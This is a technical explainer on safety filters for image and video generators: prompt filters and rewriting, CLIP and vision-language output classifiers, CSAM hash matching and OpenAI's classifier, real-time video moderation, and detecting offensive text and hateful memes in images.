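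It is also possible to leave the words alone and adjust their embeddings. When the *InGuard* classifier grades a prompt as risky but not bad enough to block, the system works out which tokens seem to carry the risk. It then mixes each token's embedding p with a cleaned version p̂, from which it has removed the directions that correspond to concepts such as blood or nudity:

new embedding = (1 − g)p + g p̂

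The weight g runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the token's risk score, so a doubtful word loses part of its meaning and a clearly risky one loses nearly all of the unwanted part. Wang and colleagues report that this made 30 to 68 percent of unsafe images safe, depending on the generator. It also noticeably changed 1.2 to 7.5 percent of the originally harmless images from flagged prompts. Because 70 percent of unsafe images stayed unsafe on the worst generator, an operator who relies on this method needs another check after it.

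### VALOR, stage by stage

VALOR, the system that Zhao and colleagues built, combines filters with rewriting and a check on the result.

Detection starts with three tests, and a prompt that fails any of them counts as unsafe. The system looks for blocked words. It then compares the prompt's embedding with those of known unsafe phrases and flags the prompt if any similarity is too high. The last test looks for elements that are harmless separately but offensive together. It compares the prompt with a set of sensitive places and a set of inappropriate acts, and flags it only if

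max cos(prompt, place) > τ and max cos(prompt, act) > τ

where τ is a threshold. Pole dancing at a party passes, but pole dancing in a session of Congress does not.

A further step parses the prompt's grammar to find words such as "forbidden" or "banned" applied to something unsafe. The system sends "naked running is forbidden" for rewriting, for example, even though the sentence expresses disapproval of nudity.

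A chat model rewrites the prompt using one of three sets of instructions, depending on whether the problem is ordinary unsafe content, a breach of social norms or a prohibition. The instructions for ordinary unsafe content are to remove the harmful elements and use neutral language, metaphors or abstract symbols. The new prompt must pass a safety check before it replaces the old one.

VALOR runs each generated image through an image checker. If the checker finds the image unsafe, VALOR adds a phrase to the prompt to request an artistic illustration with a respectful composition, then generates a new image. The published procedure does not check this second image, so a cautious operator would add that check.

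Zhao and colleagues tested VALOR with four chat models and four image generators. They wrote two sets of prompts, one about ambiguous intentions such as prohibitions and one about social norms, and also used existing sets of sexual, offensive and harmless prompts.

VALOR's accuracy depended heavily on the chat model it used. With the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, it classified at least 98.9 percent of the ambiguous prompts correctly. With a smaller Qwen model, it missed about a third of those that needed attention. On sexual prompts, VALOR with a DeepSeek chat model raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's share of safe images from 67.9 to 92.7 percent. A rival method that erases concepts from the generator reached 92.9 percent, but its images matched the prompts less well by an automated score. VALOR left that score unchanged on harmless captions. Against prompts designed to evade safeguards,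 it removed at least 98 percent of the harmful content.

The results on social norms are harder to interpret. About 63 percent of those prompts were unsafe, yet the image checker classified at least 84.9 percent of the images as safe with no protection in place. Zhao and colleagues take this as support for their dataset. Another explanation is that the checker doesn't detect this kind of harm, since an image of dancers in a parliament may not contain nudity or blood.

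A version of VALOR that rewrote every prompt without any detection produced 97.3 percent safe images, slightly more than the full system's 96.8 percent, but it also rewrote every harmless request. Detection therefore mainly protects ordinary users from unwanted changes. Removing the social-norms test lowered detection accuracy only from 90.5 to 88.8 percent, even on prompts about social norms. The same pair of models scored 93.4 percent in the main experiment, so a gap that small may be chance.

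VALOR added between 0.6 and 2.5 seconds per prompt. At worst, this more than doubled the wait for Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 1.8 to 4.3 seconds. Stable Diffusion 3.5 already took 35.5 seconds, so few users would notice the added delay.

### Other languages and dialects

Most of the evidence so far concerns standard English. *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI* (2025) covered almost 120,000 prompts from open safety datasets for image generators, and 98.4 percent of them were in English.

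In an early comparison in 2024, Pladet sent 500 sexual prompts in English and 500 in Dutch to both DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 1.5. DALL·E 3 blocked 95 percent of the English prompts and 94 percent of the Dutch ones. Stable Diffusion 1.5 blocked 58 percent in English and only 11 percent in Dutch. Results from other languages are easy to misread, and this difference could be mistaken for a serious gap in the filter.

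Dutch prompts got past Stable Diffusion's filter more often than English ones, largely because they produced less nudity to block. The filter examines the finished image, not the prompt, and the model often failed to understand Dutch. Of the 443 pictures it released for Dutch prompts, only 11 contained any nudity by Pladet's grading, compared with 50 of the 212 it released for English prompts.

Image generators are less likely to produce unsafe images from prompts in a language they don't understand, but this protection disappears as models learn more languages. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) reports a test with Chinese prompts in which two diffusion models produced no unsafe images, only damaged or unrelated ones. Generators built on multimodal language models understood the requests and often drew unsafe pictures. A newer generator therefore needs a prompt filter that understands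 every language the generator does.

Kim and colleagues provide newer measurements for dialects. They had GPT-5.4 translate 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts from standard American English into each of five other varieties of English. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that each filter caught, followed by the share of harmless prompts that it wrongly flagged, for standard English and three of the five varieties.

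| Filter | Standard American | African American | Chicano | Jamaican |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | 72% / 16% | 88% / 32% | 76% / 44% | 73% / 8% |
| Latent Guard | 37% / 4% | 52% / 8% | 45% / 3% | 42% / 6% |
| OpenAI's moderation API | 30% / 0.2% | 27% / 0.1% | 28% / 0.2% | 25% / 0.2% |

NSFW-T wrongly flagged harmless prompts in Chicano English almost three times as often as in standard English. OpenAI's filter hardly ever made that mistake, but it missed most of the harmful prompts in every language variety, and slightly more of them in dialect. It caught 32 percent of the harmful prompts in standard German and 24 percent in Bavarian, compared with 28 percent in standard Arabic and 25 percent in Egyptian Arabic. Some of the misses may reflect different definitions of harm, because the test prompts cover 14 categories that OpenAI didn't choose.

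The NSFW-T classifier seems to have learned to associate certain ways of speaking with harm, and unfamiliar spelling doesn't explain its higher scores for dialect. Kim and colleagues also added random typos to prompts, enough to shift each prompt's embedding as far as the dialect had. A harmless request for an image of a boy on a skateboard scored 0.05 in standard English, 0.04 with typos and 0.92 in African American English.

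Adding a small amount of dialect data to the training set may fix this problem. When the researchers trained a similar classifier only on standard English, its false positive rate for dialects differed from its rate for standard English by an average of 11.5 percentage points. When dialect prompts made up 1 percent of the training data, the difference fell to about 0.1 points. However, the dialect prompts used for training and testing were machine translations that no native speakers checked, so real users' prompts could be harder to classify.

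People also mix languages in a single prompt. *Going PLACES* (2026) found that filters missed a substantial share of mixed-language prompts whose English versions they had flagged.

### What a prompt filter cannot know

Even a filter that understood every language perfectly would judge only the request, and the same request can produce different images in different generators. When Wang and colleagues gave the same pornographic prompts to five generators, FLUX.2 klein produced a violating image 30.5 percent of the time, and HunyuanImage 2.1 did so 76.9 percent of the time. A filter threshold that suits one of these models will be too strict or too lenient for the other, so Wang and colleagues set thresholds separately for each generator. Harmless prompts can also produce violating images, at rates of up to 3.2 percent in some groups of prompts. For example, a harmless prompt containing the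 word "zombie" may lead to gore because the model has learned to associate the two.

A filter also has no information about how the picture will be used. "We know where you live" could be a pizza delivery company's slogan, but it is a threat on a card sent anonymously by post. The prompt "a card that says We know where you live" and the resulting card are the same in both cases.

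## Checking the finished image

An output filter can catch gore in an image generated from a harmless prompt about a zombie. Unlike a prompt, an image doesn't state its subject in words, so the software first has to convert the pixels into something it can compare with a rule.

### The Stable Diffusion filter of 2022

The output filter that came with Stable Diffusion in 2022 used CLIP for this conversion. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption end up with similar embeddings. A program can therefore measure how close a picture is to a phrase such as "a bowl of fruit", even if nobody has labelled the picture.

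The filter stores the embeddings of 17 forbidden concepts, each with its own threshold. It computes the embedding v of the finished picture and blocks the picture if, for any concept embedding c_i with threshold t_i,

cos(v, c_i) = (v · c_i) / (‖v‖ ‖c_i‖) > t_i

When the filter blocks an image, the user gets a black image instead. The 17 concepts it checks for are all sexual, so it does not detect gore or hate. Three more concepts describe children, and a match with any of them makes the other thresholds slightly stricter.

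Suppose a policy bans explicit sexual images, and the filter gives six pictures these invented scores. Each score is for the concept closest to the picture. For simplicity, all concepts share one threshold.

| Picture | Breaks the policy? | Highest similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Bowl of fruit | No | 0.11 |
| Swimmers at a pool | No | 0.19 |
| Explicit cartoon | Yes | 0.21 |
| Breastfeeding leaflet | No | 0.23 |
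| Explicit photograph in poor light | Yes | 0.24 |
| Explicit photograph in good light | Yes | 0.29 |

With a threshold of 0.25, the filter blocks only the last picture. Precision is 100 percent, but recall is 33 percent. Lowering the threshold to 0.20 catches all three violations and also blocks the leaflet, so recall rises to 100 percent and precision falls to 75 percent. At 0.18, the filter also blocks the swimmers without catching any more violations.

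Because the leaflet scores higher than the cartoon, no threshold would release the leaflet and stop the cartoon. Doing so would require a filter that scored the pictures differently. Li, Shi and colleagues note in *T2ISafety* that filters built on CLIP often struggle with context and miss violations. This is probably partly because a single embedding summarises the whole picture, and a leaflet and an explicit photograph can both show a lot of bare skin. Misses were common with Pladet's English prompts, where nearly a quarter of the released pictures contained some nudity.

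### Classifiers that read a policy

A list of concept embeddings also can't easily express an exception such as "unless the image is medical". A vision-language model can account for the exception because it receives the rule in words. It converts the image into tokens, processes them together with the written rule, and answers whether the image breaks it.

ShieldGemma 2, a Google model with four billion parameters, answers "Yes" or "No" to one policy at a time. Its standard policies cover sexually explicit, violent and dangerous content. Before choosing a word, the model gives each possible answer a raw score, and the operator can turn those scores into a probability:

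P(violation) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Here a is the score for "Yes" and b is the score for "No". If a is 2 and b is 0.5, the probability is 0.82. As with the CLIP filter, the operator still has to choose a threshold, but the probability now depends on the wording of the policy as well as the picture.

LlavaGuard, an open model from academic researchers, returns a rating, a category and a written rationale. An operator can edit its policy, for instance to allow nudity on an art site.

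Both models are limited by their policies, which cover sex, violence and danger. They missed the demeaning pictures in Xu and colleagues' study of disability, such as one of a blind person drawn with mechanical eyes.

Training on labelled images can teach a model where a policy's boundaries lie. Li and colleagues built a dataset for this purpose. They started with about 70,000 prompts, mostly from public collections, and sorted them into 44 categories of toxicity, privacy and fairness. They then generated pictures with several models and added real photographs. Two people labelled each picture independently, and a third decided when they disagreed. This produced 68,000 labelled images, from which the team set aside about 2,000 generated images and some real photographs for testing. The prompts behind the generated test images did not appear in the training set.

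Li and colleagues used this data to train ImageGuard, a classifier based on an existing vision-language model. Its instructions describe the task, define each category and specify the format of the answer, which is as short as "unsafe, violence". They also added cross-attention layers, which in an image generator let each position in the picture collect information from the prompt. ImageGuard's layers work in the opposite direction. The words of the instructions supply the queries and the picture supplies the keys and values, so each word collects information from the relevant parts of the picture. The word "blood", for example, can give most weight to a red patch. A learned factor controls how much of this information enters the text. It starts at zero so that the new layers don't disrupt the original model early in training.

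Li and colleagues report that ImageGuard clearly outperformed earlier evaluators and detected risks that the GPT models of the time missed. The comparison somewhat favours ImageGuard, because its training data and the test were labelled under the same rules. A general model had to infer from the definitions alone how the annotators would label borderline images. Each image has only one category label, for its main problem, so the dataset can't be used to test whether a classifier notices a second one. ImageGuard's underlying model takes images at fairly low resolution, so it probably reads small lettering poorly.

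The team then used ImageGuard to grade 15 diffusion models. Many still tended to produce toxic images, and privacy protection varied widely, even among models with defences such as concept erasure. For toxicity and privacy, the measure was the share of safe images, as in Hao and colleagues' work. For fairness, ImageGuard labels the apparent gender, age and race of the people in the pictures, and the score measures how far the results are from an even split:

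unfairness = 1 − H(P) / log n

n is the number of groups, and H(P) is the entropy of the results, which is highest when all groups appear equally often. If the prompt "a person who is attractive" produces 90 women and 10 men, the score is 0.53. An even split scores 0, and 100 women would score 1. Li and colleagues found persistent problems with race. An output filter that examines one picture at a time can't find this kind of harm, since none of the 100 pictures is unacceptable by itself.

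### Reasoning before the verdict

LlavaGuard writes its rating before its rationale, so the rationale can't have influenced the rating. Other models reason first, so they can list what is in the picture, compare it with each clause of the policy and check the exceptions before giving a verdict. Reasoning first should help most with rules that have several conditions. Xu and colleagues' work offers some support, since breaking the task into questions was one of the changes that helped GPT-4o recognise demeaning pictures of disability.

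The reasoning also helps people correct the system. If the reasoning mentions blood but the picture shows spilled paint, the developer knows that the problem is the model's perception, not the policy. But a plausible explanation doesn't prove that the verdict is right, or even that the model reached it for the stated reasons.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* explains that gpt-oss-safeguard reasons in this way but classifies messages and chats, not images. An operator could first have another model describe each image in words, but the verdict could then miss details the description left out.

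Reasoning takes time because the model has to write more. At 100 tokens a second, a four-token verdict takes 0.04 seconds and 300 tokens of reasoning take three seconds. For 10,000 images, the verdicts take about seven minutes to write and the reasoning takes more than eight hours. As with prompts, an operator can let a fast classifier decide the clear cases and send only the doubtful ones to a reasoning model. The delay matters less for a still image that took 30 seconds to generate than for live video.

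### Matching known abuse images

Detecting CSAM requires dedicated tools. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* for developers warns that the company's general moderation service is no substitute for them. The service's category for sexual content involving minors applies only to text, so a developer who relied on the service to check images would have no specific test for CSAM.

Hash matching, the older of the two main methods, compares a picture's fingerprint with those of abuse images that experts have already verified. An ordinary file fingerprint changes completely if someone resizes the picture, but a perceptual hash depends on how the picture looks, so resizing or compression changes it little. One simple kind shrinks the picture to a small grey grid and records whether each cell is brighter than the next, which gives a string of, for example, 64 ones and zeros. A compressed copy might differ from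 the original in three places, while an unrelated picture would differ in about half of the 64. A program that accepts up to eight differences would recognise the copy.

The developer needs matching software, such as PhotoDNA, and a list of hashes. Not every supplier provides both. NCMEC, the centre that receives American providers' reports, maintains several hash lists, including one of AI-generated CSAM. Hash matching can therefore stop people from uploading a generated image again after someone has found and verified it.

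Hash matching can't recognise a newly generated image, because the image isn't on any list yet. For the operator of a generator, it is mainly useful for checking uploads and training data. The video company Runway compares all user uploads with hash databases and, according to its *Our Approach to Child Safety*, also uses hash matching to keep sexual content involving minors out of its training data. OpenAI likewise removes such material from its training data and reports confirmed cases.

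Finding new images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) requires a classifier, which estimates from the image itself how likely it is to be CSAM. Thorn and Google have offered such classifiers. Google's assigns each file a priority for human review, with the most likely cases first.

### OpenAI's CSAM classifier

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new image classifier. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), vetted organisations can use it for free. It is the first widely available CSAM classifier to signal separately whether material may be AI-generated. That signal could help investigators decide which cases to examine first, although an AI-generated image may still show a real child.

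OpenAI (2026) published a model card with the classifier. A model card explains how developers built and tested a model and where it performs badly. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls it the first model card for any CSAM classifier. ROOST is a non-profit that makes free safety software, including Coop, a review tool that now works with the classifier.

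Possessing CSAM is a crime in most of the world, so a company can't simply collect examples for training. OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on access-controlled data from past cases, through a partnership with NCMEC. The card defines the classifier's categories, but the field has no shared standard for them. Two classifiers may therefore put the same image in different categories and both be correct by their own definitions, so their published scores aren't directly comparable.

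OpenAI evaluated the classifier offline, on labelled images kept out of training, and online, on images users had uploaded. In the online evaluation, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48 percent fewer images than its existing tool and find roughly the same number of abusive ones. Images flagged by the new classifier were about twice as likely to contain abuse as those flagged by the existing tool. For example, if the existing tool flags 1,000 images and 100 of them are abusive, its precision is 10 percent. If the new classifier flags 520 and finds the same 100, its precision is 19 percent.

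The result doesn't show how many abusive images both tools missed. Somebody would have to review a sample of the images that neither tool flagged to find out, and the sample would have to be huge if the material is very rare. The offline test can measure recall because every image in it already has a label.

Its precision, on the other hand, doesn't carry over to ordinary traffic, where violations are much rarer. Let π be the share of images that are abusive, R the recall and F the false positive rate. Then

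precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Take an invented classifier with a recall of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent.

| Share of images that are abusive | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% |

Offline test sets usually contain a large share of abusive images, because a test with only one or two would measure very little. OpenAI's comparison of its two tools avoids this problem because both examined the same kind of traffic. But another company shouldn't expect the same factor of two, because on a service where abusive images were common, most flags from either tool would be right and the new classifier would have less to improve.

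Three companies that tested the classifier early also reported results, and each measured something different. At fal, which hosts image and video generators, reviewers confirmed 72 percent of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. This figure measures precision for those flags only. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. Some of the other flags may still have been correct, so this isn't a precision figure. SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90 percent of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, a measure of recall.

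### Who the classifier misses

The card also breaks down recall by age, race and sex. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) highlights the results for race. The main signal flagged about 61.3 percent of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with between 84.5 and 90.3 percent for the other groups.

If the test images resemble real cases, abuse of Black children is considerably more likely to go undetected. Combined figures for all children could easily hide this if Black children made up a small part of the test. Performance was also weaker on images of the youngest children.

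Rodriguez and colleagues want OpenAI to investigate the cause and demonstrate improvement. Unbalanced training data is an obvious possible cause, but the card uses US racial categories, which don't measure skin tone or other visible features. Results grouped by skin tone, lighting and image quality would probably be more useful for finding the problem. In the meantime, an operator can lower the threshold for everyone, which should catch more abuse of Black children but would also give reviewers more harmless pictures to check.

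The researchers still consider the card real progress. Other suppliers don't publish comparable figures, so nobody outside those companies can tell whether their classifiers do better, and a safety team can't plan around a weakness it doesn't know about. The researchers worry that criticizing the first company to disclose such a gap could discourage the rest. One of the researchers, Camille François, works at ROOST, which was OpenAI's launch partner, so the praise isn't wholly independent, but the article also highlights the card's most damaging number.

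The figures come from OpenAI's own tests. The card calls for shared, independent benchmarks of CSAM detectors, and ROOST has begun researching how accurate these detectors are. OpenAI has not yet tested the classifier on video.

### From a flag to a report

A flag from any of these classifiers is an estimate, so a person should check the image before anyone reports it. OpenAI gives the new classifier only to organisations that can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. Its guidance recommends that people review high-confidence and high-severity cases, following a written plan that sets out who makes each decision and how to escalate urgent cases. Cases where a child is in immediate danger should go to the emergency services.

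Low precision wastes reviewers' time and sometimes harms their health. Suppose a company gets 10,000 flags a month and each takes two minutes to review. Cutting flags by 48 percent would save 160 hours of work a month. Most of the pictures no longer reviewed would be harmless, so reviewers would still see about as much real abuse as before. OpenAI advises companies to train and support these reviewers and to use tools that limit unnecessary exposure.

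Along with the image, a report should give NCMEC information that helps it identify the suspect and send the case to the right jurisdiction. OpenAI therefore tells developers to include details such as IP addresses and device identifiers, and to keep records in case the police ask for more. This makes it important for an image generator to link each upload or request to a particular account. Developers who build on OpenAI's image service can send a scrambled identifier for each user, which lets OpenAI trace abuse to one person without learning that person's name.

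A small developer may have none of this. ROOST says that a handful of companies make the vast majority of reports to child safety hotlines, while thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing. Coop offers review queues, appeals and reporting to NCMEC for free. If more companies use such tools, reports may rise even if abuse doesn't.

The law can also complicate reporting, because many definitions of CSAM are older than image generators. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks American state legislatures to make clear that their laws cover generated and digitally altered material.

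When someone tries to find abusive material through ChatGPT, OpenAI now shows a warning, removes the conversation and suspends access for 24 hours, though specialist support remains available. Repeated violations can lead to longer suspensions, a closed account or a report to the authorities. The approach is based on the assumption that some people will stop if they face consequences and are offered help early enough.

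### Video that users watch as it forms

All the checks so far work only if the operator can hold the image back until the filter has finished. Real-time video generators show each moment as they create it, so the viewer sees the output before anyone can check all of it. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) describes the system Runway designed for this problem in September 2026.

Runway first checks the prompt and any uploaded image or video, and this check has to be faster than usual so that the stream can start promptly. During generation, the system sends frames to a classifier while the user watches, and it stops the stream if the classifier finds a violation. When the video is complete, Runway checks it as a whole before the user can download or share it. This last check is necessary because a sequence can be harmful even when its individual frames are harmless. A frame of a man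 raising his hand, for example, could come from a greeting or an assault.

The classifier, CoPE-B from the company Zentropi, has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion at each step. This design, called a mixture of experts, sends each piece of input through only a few specialised parts of the network. The model responds about as fast as an ordinary one with four billion parameters but can use the knowledge of a much larger one. Runway's safety review takes less than half a second on average.

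At 24 frames a second, half a second is 12 frames, enough for a viewer to recognise what is on the screen. The half second is also an average, so some violations presumably stay on the screen for longer. In Runway's tests, the check on the request stopped the worst content before the stream began, but borderline requests sometimes got through and briefly showed banned content, such as a woman's nipples, before the system cut the stream.

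An operator could avoid most of these glimpses by delaying the stream for a second and checking frames during the delay, as broadcasters do with live television. But a user steering a generated scene would notice a one-second lag after every command, and for many products that would defeat the purpose of generating video in real time.

The final check on live video can keep harmful material from spreading, but by then the user has already watched some of it. Half a second of adult nudity is a minor failure in most products, but with CSAM it is a serious one. For the worst categories, operators therefore have to rely much more on checking requests and on training the model not to produce the material. Runway checks every uploaded image and video against hash lists and with a CSAM classifier before streaming begins.

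## Finding harmful text inside an image

A filter that checks only for nudity and blood will let through a picture of a panda holding a sign with a slur on it. Text can also be harmful without being rude, as in an infographic that explains how to make a poison. Even a harmless caption on a harmless picture can be insulting. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test of whether software can detect such combinations. In one of its examples, the caption "love the way you smell today", which would be a compliment over a picture of roses, becomes an insult over a picture of a skunk.

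Different kinds of harmful text need different checks. Software that reads the text in an image can find a slur. It can also transcribe the instructions in an infographic, but a person or another model has to judge whether they are dangerous. A compliment written on a picture of a skunk can be an insult, so a check has to consider the words and the picture together.

### Locate, read, score, blur

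*Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2025) describes the obvious way to catch offensive words. A text detector draws a box around each piece of text in the finished picture. OCR software reads each box, and the program joins the words in reading order, because a phrase on a poster often runs over several lines. A toxicity classifier then scores the combined text. Kumar and colleagues use Detoxify, which is open source and returns a score between 0 and 1. If the score passes the operator's threshold, the program blocks the picture or blurs the box.

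Blurring works for a street scene with one offensive word in the graffiti. If the offensive text is in the greeting on a birthday card, blurring it would spoil the card, so the operator might as well block the image and generate another.

Each step can miss some of the offensive words, and the losses compound. Suppose the detector finds 97 percent of them, OCR reads 95 percent of those correctly, and the classifier flags 95 percent of what it receives. The whole system catches 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 87.5 percent.

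The classifier also evaluates the words without the picture. On a hospital poster, "yellow fever" means the disease, but Kumar and colleagues point out that next to certain groups of people it can suggest a sexual preference. None of the toxicity classifiers they tried flagged such terms.

### One wrong letter

A program that checks OCR output for exact matches with a list of banned words can miss an insult that a person would still see in the picture. For example, OCR may read "idiot" as "idlot", either because i and l look alike or because the generator drew the letter badly.

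The usual remedy is to measure how different two words are. Their edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. A program can work it out from shorter pieces of the two words:

D(i, j) = min{ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c }

D(i, j) is the distance between the first i letters of one word and the first j letters of the other. The three options correspond to deleting a letter, inserting one, and moving on to the next pair of letters. c is 0 if the current letters match and 1 if the program must substitute one for the other. If i or j is 0, the distance equals the other number.

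| OCR output | Edits from "idiot" | Exact list | List that allows one edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 0 | Blocks | Blocks |
| idlot | 1 | Misses | Blocks |
| idiom | 1 | Releases | Wrongly blocks |
| idol | 2 | Releases | Releases |

Allowing one edit when matching text against the blocked word "idiot" catches "idlot" but also blocks a language school's "idiom of the week". An operator can reduce such mistakes by applying the tolerance only to strings that aren't in a dictionary. The filter then lets "idiom" through and still catches "idlot", but it misses an insult that an error has turned into another real word.

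Another option is to count likely letter confusions as less than a full edit. If swapping i for l counts as 0.2 edits, swapping t for m counts as 1, and the limit is 0.5, the program blocks "idlot" as a match for "idiot" but allows "idiom". The limit should also depend on word length, since a five-letter word usually has more real words within one edit than a twelve-letter word does.

### What ToxicBench measured

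Kumar and colleagues built ToxicBench to measure how well generators draw offensive words and how well filters find them. It combines 218 prompt templates, such as a request for a little panda holding a sign, with 437 offensive English words. The researchers started with 2,954 words from two public lists and kept those that Detoxify scored above 0.9. They randomly assigned 337 words to training and 100 to testing, which gives 73,466 training prompts and 21,800 test prompts. Because no word appears in both sets, a repaired generator can't pass the test just by learning to avoid the training words.

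Most of the metrics compare pictures from before and after such a repair. An OCR program called EasyOCR reads the text in each picture, and a character F1 score and the edit distance measure how closely that text matches the requested word. A good repair makes the match worse for offensive words but doesn't change it for harmless ones. Kernel Inception Distance measures how much the pictures have changed overall, and a CLIP score measures how well they fit the prompt.

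Ordinary edit distance is misleading when a generator adds text that nobody requested. For example, a request for the word "Newspaper" may produce a whole front page. Kumar and colleagues therefore introduced an n-gram version:

d_ngram(w, T) = min over runs r in T of d(w, r)

Here w is the requested text, T is all the text OCR found, and r is any run of up to n + 1 adjacent words in T, where n is the number of words in w. If the requested text is OPEN and the sign reads OPEN DAILY FROM NINE, the ordinary distance is 16, one for each extra letter and space. The n-gram distance is 0 because one of the runs is exactly OPEN.

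The researchers also asked five generators for pictures containing offensive words and ran three detectors on the results. The multi-headed detector, like the Stable Diffusion filter, looks for unsafe scenes, not text.

| Generator | OCR and Detoxify | Stable Diffusion filter | Multi-headed detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 90.8% | 46.5% | 16.2% |
| SD3 | 76.4% | 33.2% | 14.0% |
| Infinity | 64.8% | 31.2% | 9.7% |
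| DeepFloyd IF | 60.6% | 34.3% | 6.4% |
| SDXL | 49.7% | 27.5% | 6.6% |

Detoxify flagged every word when given the prompt text directly, so the misses in the second column come from the generator drawing the words and OCR reading them. FLUX spelled words most accurately of the five generators, so OCR read more of them correctly and fewer misspellings reached the classifier. Generators have since become much better at spelling, which makes an offensive word clearer to viewers but should also make it easier to detect.

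The half of SDXL's pictures in which no insult was detected probably includes some that contained only gibberish. To measure recall, people would first have to decide which pictures contained a recognisable insult. At least some of the misses did, because Kumar and colleagues show pictures from SD3 whose extracted text scored below 0.1 although a person would recognise the offensive word at once.

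The results are too favourable in another respect. Because the researchers used Detoxify to choose the words, the test excludes offensive words that Detoxify would miss, some of which will appear in real requests. The comparison also leaves out harmless signs, so it doesn't measure how many the procedure would wrongly flag.

The Stable Diffusion filter detected harmful text surprisingly well, even though it wasn't designed to read. Kumar and colleagues credit its CLIP model, which can partly read text in a picture. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) suggests the same explanation for why a CLIP classifier given only a meme's picture clearly beat one given only its text. But the Stable Diffusion filter's stored concepts are all sexual, so it presumably catches sexual words more often than ethnic slurs.

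### Models that guess the word

A vision-language model can replace both the OCR program and the toxicity classifier, because it can read a sign and judge it in one step. However, while traditional OCR programs identify characters mainly by their shapes, a vision-language model also predicts which word is likely, and it sometimes outputs that word when the image contains something else.

In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) altered about 5 percent of the characters on each of 1,455 pages of English, Chinese and Korean text. They then had 15 systems extract the text, with no instructions about how to treat damaged words, and counted any departure from the altered text as an error. On the English pages, the alterations raised the error rate of two traditional OCR programs by at most 0.7 percentage points. The increase reached 6.9 points for general vision-language models,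 although Gemini 3 Flash's error rate changed by no more than about 0.2 points.

Many of the errors were silent corrections. When GPT-5.4-mini misread a scrambled English word, it gave the original, correctly spelled word 24 percent of the time. For olmOCR, a vision-language model specialised in documents, the share was 59 percent, while the traditional programs never did this.

Lee and colleagues then had one small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, read single highlighted words with their inner letters scrambled. It corrected about 8 to 10 percent of the words with four to six letters, 3 percent of those with seven, and none of the longer ones. The rates are uncertain because there were only about 70 words of each of the shorter lengths, but many insults are short. The model gave the scrambled words more attention than the intact ones, so it had detected the damage. It corrected a word when its internal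 encoding of the scrambled version stayed close to that of the original.

Silent correction can help a moderator, who needs to know what word viewers will see, because people also read "idlot" as "idiot". It is a fault for a lawyer who needs an exact transcript. The model can also guess wrong. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026), DeepSeek-OCR correctly read "ayreadl" as "already", but it read a scrambled "repeated" as "expected". A wrong guess like this could hide an insult or create one. For example, a model might read a smudged "idiot" on a poster about English grammar as "idiom", because that word may be likelier in that context.

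Generated images are especially likely to prompt such guesses because they often have meaningless lettering in the background. *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025) reports that multimodal models read real words on signs accurately but fail on meaningless strings that look like words. Damage to one word can also cause errors in nearby words. In Lee and colleagues' test, Qwen3-VL-4B misread 0.4 percent of the words on clean English pages. When they scrambled some of the words, it misread 2.9 percent of the rest.

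An operator can run a traditional OCR program and a vision-language model on the same image and look more closely when the two readings disagree. If either reading is clearly offensive, blocking the image is usually safer.

### Other scripts

ToxicBench is entirely in English. In Lee and colleagues' tests, altering the text reduced accuracy more in Korean than in English. GPT-5.4-mini's error rate, for example, rose by an average of 4.2 points in Korean and 1.5 in English. In Chinese, traditional OCR lost most of its advantage. Several vision-language models, including Qwen3-VL-4B and Gemini 3 Flash, handled the alterations about as well as Tesseract, a traditional program. *Reading or Guessing?* (2026) documents the same kind of failure in editions of ancient Greek.

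Edit-distance matching also works less well in some scripts. Many Chinese words have only two characters, so a filter that allows one wrong character would match many unrelated words. Operators therefore need separate word lists, tolerances and tests for each script their generator can draw.

### When the caption and picture are both harmless

Kiela and colleagues built the Hateful Memes dataset so that software could not solve it by reading the captions alone. They selected memes from more than a million images posted in public social media groups and rebuilt them with licensed stock photographs. They removed every meme that contained a slur, because a slur is offensive without the picture. They then tried to make harmless versions of the hateful memes by changing only the picture or only the caption. The finished dataset has 10,000 memes.

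The twins defeat any system that scores the caption and the picture separately and adds the scores. Let t be the caption's score, p the picture's score and L the limit above which the system blocks a meme. The system should block the skunk with "love the way you smell today". It should also block another of Kiela and colleagues' examples, a tumbleweed with "look how many people love you":

t₁ + p₁ > L and t₂ + p₂ > L

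If somebody swaps the two captions, the results are puzzling but not insulting, so the system should release both:

t₁ + p₂ ≤ L and t₂ + p₁ ≤ L

Adding the first pair of conditions gives t₁ + t₂ + p₁ + p₂ > 2L, and adding the second gives t₁ + t₂ + p₁ + p₂ ≤ 2L. No set of scores can satisfy both, so the system has to examine how the caption and the picture relate to each other.

The 2020 results fit this argument. Half of the test memes were hateful, so guessing would score 50 percent. A classifier given only the picture scored 52.7 percent, one given only the text scored 62.8, and averaging the outputs of two such classifiers gave 63.2. The best model that processed text and picture together reached 69.5 percent, and trained people reached 84.7. Kiela and colleagues supplied the text of each meme to the models, so the models' scores don't reflect errors in reading text from the image.

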